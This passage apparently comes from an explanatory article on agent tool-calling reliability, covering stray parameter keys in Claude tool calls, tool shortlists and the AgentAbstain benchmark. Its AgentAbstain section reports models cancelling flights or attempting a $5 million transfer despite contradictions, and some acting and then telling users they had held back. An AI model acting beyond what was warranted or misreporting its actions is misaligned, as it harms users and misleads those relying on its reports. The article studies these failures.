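BFCL's multi-turn tests include a long-context version that adds large amounts of irrelevant data. *Synthesize and Reward* trained its models on conversations of two or three user turns, with at most ten assistant turns in each rollout.

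| Model | Gain on standard conversations | Gain on long-context conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.0 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.5 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +5.5 | +2.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | −1.5 | −2.5 |

All four models did slightly worse out of training on the long version than on the standard one. The long version gives the model more to read but no more bookings to make, so it tests only part of what makes a long task difficult. Errors also accumulate in a task with many calls. If each of twelve bookings has a 95% chance of succeeding and the errors are independent, all twelve succeed only 54% of the time.

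### An editing tool that newer Claude models get wrong

Developers can also rename a tool's parameters or nest its arguments without changing what the tool does. The public evidence on whether reliability carries over to these changes is weaker. T-Eval presents its tasks in two formats, JSON and plain strings, but Abdelaziz and colleagues report only the average of the two. They also didn't test whether removing the lists of allowed values from the training schemas helped. A more direct experiment would rename a benchmark's parameters, nest them one level deeper, and run the same model on the original and modified versions before and after training.

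The stray keys that Ronacher reported in July 2026 may be this kind of failure in deployed models. His observations and his explanation have very different support, so they are best judged separately.

Pi's editing tool takes a file path and a list of edits, each with an `oldText` and a `newText`. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 both added extra keys to the edits. The keys varied widely and included `type`, `matchCase`, `notes`, `cost` and `oldText2`. Older Claude models didn't do this, and neither did the OpenAI Codex models tested.

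The failure also depended on the conversation history. It never occurred in a new conversation that just asked for an edit. Ronacher could reproduce it only in sessions where the model read files, diagnosed a problem and then wrote an edit of several lines. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. A developer who tested tools only with single requests would have missed the problem.

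The difference between newer and older models could be smaller than it looks, because the transcripts come from only one user and there is no count of how often Ronacher ran each model.

He thinks this happens because Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code, its own coding harness, or in something similar. He inspected Claude Code's program and found that it accepts alternative parameter names, converts values to the right type, repairs broken characters and silently drops unknown keys. If reinforcement learning uses such a harness, a call with an unknown key still completes the task and earns the reward.

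Suppose that in GRPO training, eight rollouts fix the same bug and four of them include a stray key in a tool call. If the harness drops the key, all eight receive a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about stray keys. A strict harness might not help by itself, because the four rollouts could get an error, correct the call, fix the bug and still receive 1. The reward would also have to penalize failed calls, as the validity term in *Synthesize and Reward* does when a server returns an error.

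This explains why the habit could survive training, but not where it came from. Ronacher suggests that the model has learned the input format of Claude Code's editing tool, which takes an old string, a new string and an optional flag called `replace_all`. Pi's tool has no such flag, so the model makes up a name where the flag would go. That fits the variety of invented keys and their position after the replacement text. It fits less well with keys such as `cost` and `children`, which don't resemble a flag for replacing text.

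Anthropic doesn't publish its training environments, so outsiders can't check the central assumption of Ronacher's explanation, and the company does not seem to have responded publicly to his report. But outsiders could test part of the explanation by giving Opus 4.8 the same session with four versions of the tool and counting the stray keys in its calls to each. The versions would be either flat or nested, and would use either Claude Code's parameter names or Pi's. If Ronacher is right, stray keys should be rarest with the flat version that uses Claude Code's names.

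Strict mode prevents the stray keys, but Anthropic limits how complex a tool definition can be in that mode. Silently dropping unknown keys is riskier. If the travel assistant adds `flexible_dates: true` to a booking and the harness ignores it, the user gets a fixed ticket, but the model may continue as though the dates were flexible. Returning an error at least tells the model that the option doesn't exist.

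### More tools, and shortlists that leave the right one out

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde et al., 2026) estimates that each tool's description takes about 200 tokens, so 100 tools use about 20,000 tokens before the model reads the request. It also cites earlier studies in which accuracy fell as the number of tools grew or as developers added similar ones.

A common remedy is to show the model only a shortlist. Repantis and colleagues trained a small program to choose the shortlist's length for each request. It goes down a list of tools ranked by similarity to the request and decides after each one whether to stop. If the shortlist contains the right tool, the reward is $\log_2(N/K)$, where $N$ is the total number of tools and $K$ the number shown. With 370 tools, the reward is 5.7 for a successful shortlist of seven and 2.9 for one of 50.

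On BFCL's tools, lists averaging 7.4 entries contained the right tool for 90.3% of requests, almost as often as fixed lists of 50. Shorter lists also helped the model choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time with lists of varying length and 87.1% with fixed lists of five. When the right tool was on the list but not at the top, the figures were 76.8% and 60.9% respectively. So even five tools can distract a frontier model, at least when they are the closest matches.

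But a shortlist can leave out the right tool, which is the problem irrelevance detection is meant to solve. If 90.3% of the lists contain the right tool, about one request in ten reaches the model without it. On ToolBench, where the program showed 4.4 tools on average, the right tool was missing for 38% of requests. The remaining tools are those most similar to the request, so they are near misses like `book_train`. Repantis and colleagues study which tools to show, but not whether the model declines when the right one is absent. A developer who introduces a shortlist should test that case separately, since a model that chose well from the full list may never have had to decline.

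### AgentAbstain's paired tasks

AgentAbstain gives the broadest recent results for deployed models in unfamiliar environments. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments with 541 tools, all generated by language models. Each pair has one version of a task in which the model should act and another that changes one thing in the request, the environment or the tools so that the model should ask or decline.

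A model passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. A program that always acts or always declines scores zero. One that ignores the task and acts with probability $p$ passes a pair with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

If a task involves changing something, such as sending an email, a program checks the log for the call and GPT-5.4 judges the reply. Both must agree that the model acted or that it held back. For tasks that only ask for information, GPT-5.4 decides alone. The scoring is fairly lenient when the model should act, because it checks whether the model took the required actions, not whether it did the whole task well.

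The changes fall into eight categories. In five, the model can detect the problem from the request and the list of tools. In the other three, it can detect the problem only by using the tools. For each category, the table gives an invented travel example and the share of pairs passed, averaged here over the 17 models.

| Category | Example | Visible | Pairs passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient tools | The user wants a booking, but no tool can make one | At the start | 67 |
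| Missing parameter | The user gives no date | At the start | 51 |
| Ambiguous action | "Sort out my Lisbon flight" | At the start | 39 |
| High stakes | The user wants every company booking canceled | At the start | 36 |
| Conflicting constraints | The flight must leave after six and land by noon that day | At the start | 33 |
| Tool failure | The booking service is down | While acting | 56 |
| Emergent risk | Changing one flight turns out to cancel the whole trip | While acting | 55 |
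| Conflicting evidence | The calendar and an email give different dates | While acting | 28 |

The point at which the problem becomes visible makes almost no difference on average. Models passed 45% of pairs in the first five categories and 46% in the last three. The kind of problem matters far more. Models detect missing or broken tools fairly well but often miss contradictions.

In 74% of the failures in the last three categories, a tool's result had already shown the problem and the model went ahead anyway, so failing to look was not the main cause. For example, a model may read a calendar and an email that give different dates, then pick one and book anyway.

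### Results by model

The columns for problems visible at the start and problems found while acting are averages of the categories in each group. All figures are percentages of pairs passed.

| Model | All categories | Visible at the start | Found while acting | Missing parameter | Tool failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 69.4 | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 66.3 |
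| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 57.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 76.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7 | 51.6 | 46.5 | 51.8 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6 | 48.5 | 51.3 | 41.3 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 46.0 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| GLM-5 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 43.9 | 49.1 | 43.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.2 | 43.4 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 41.8 | 44.6 | 46.4 | 58.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9 | 44.3 | 38.0 | 51.4 | 54.4 |
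| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 51.7 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6 | 36.9 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7 | 32.5 | 51.6 | 34.2 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 35.6 | 39.0 | 51.6 | 41.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 27.8 | 51.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 28.3 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 62.3 |

Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted every task once, so a figure for a single category could easily be off by 15 points. The top two models are statistically tied, and companies have released newer ones since these tests.

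All seven OpenAI models did better on problems they found while acting than on problems visible at the start, and the reverse was true for all three Claude models. Most of these gaps are too small to mean much individually, but their direction is consistent within each family. The harness can't fully explain this, because gpt-oss-120b ran in a different harness from the other OpenAI models. The difference between families may come from how each company trains its models, but these results can't establish that.

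The top two models got nearly the same total in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and 65.4% of those where it should hold back, while Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for holding back. If success on one version of a task were independent of success on the other, they would pass about 48% of pairs, close to the actual 46%.

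Liu and colleagues conclude that making models better at completing tasks won't by itself teach them when to stop. The near-independence of the two skills supports this, although the study compared finished models and didn't train any. Differences between model generations also fit the conclusion. The Claude and Gemini families improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting and worse at holding back.

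For a developer worried about made-up dates, the most useful figure is how often a model asked for the parameter or declined, counting only the missing-parameter pairs whose complete version it could handle. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 76.1% of the time, Opus 4.7 73.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash 36.9%. Even the best model therefore failed on about a quarter of these incomplete requests. Not all of these failures are invented values, because the benchmark also counts stopping without explanation as a failure.

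The same measure helps explain the results for failing tools. GPT-5 passed only 62.3% of those pairs because it struggled with the working versions. When it could do the working version, it always held back when the tool failed. DeepSeek V3.2 could do most of the working versions, but it held back in only 31.0% of those pairs when the tool failed.

Differences between harnesses complicate comparisons between companies' models. Every closed model ran in its own company's harness, while all the open ones ran in OpenClaw. The closed models held back correctly in 62.4% of cases and the open ones in 53.1%. Liu and colleagues report that this gap remained when they switched harnesses for four of the models, so OpenClaw probably doesn't explain all of it.

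### Irreversible actions

Models were no more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks involving such an action and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. A training reward that penalizes a wrong booking and a wrong weather lookup equally would produce this pattern, but the benchmark can't show whether that is the cause.

When models needed to hold back, they clearly did so in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8%, they took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong, and in 19.7%, they went ahead without objecting. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted and then told the user they had held back. This is probably the worst result, because a user who believes the model did nothing has no reason to undo the action.

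In one task, the user asked the model to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models canceled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

A harness can prevent some of these errors regardless of what the model has learned. For the travel assistant, it could block a flight cancellation until a search has found a replacement and the user has confirmed it. The rule would still work after the developer renamed a parameter or switched to a new model, as long as someone updated the rule when the tools changed.
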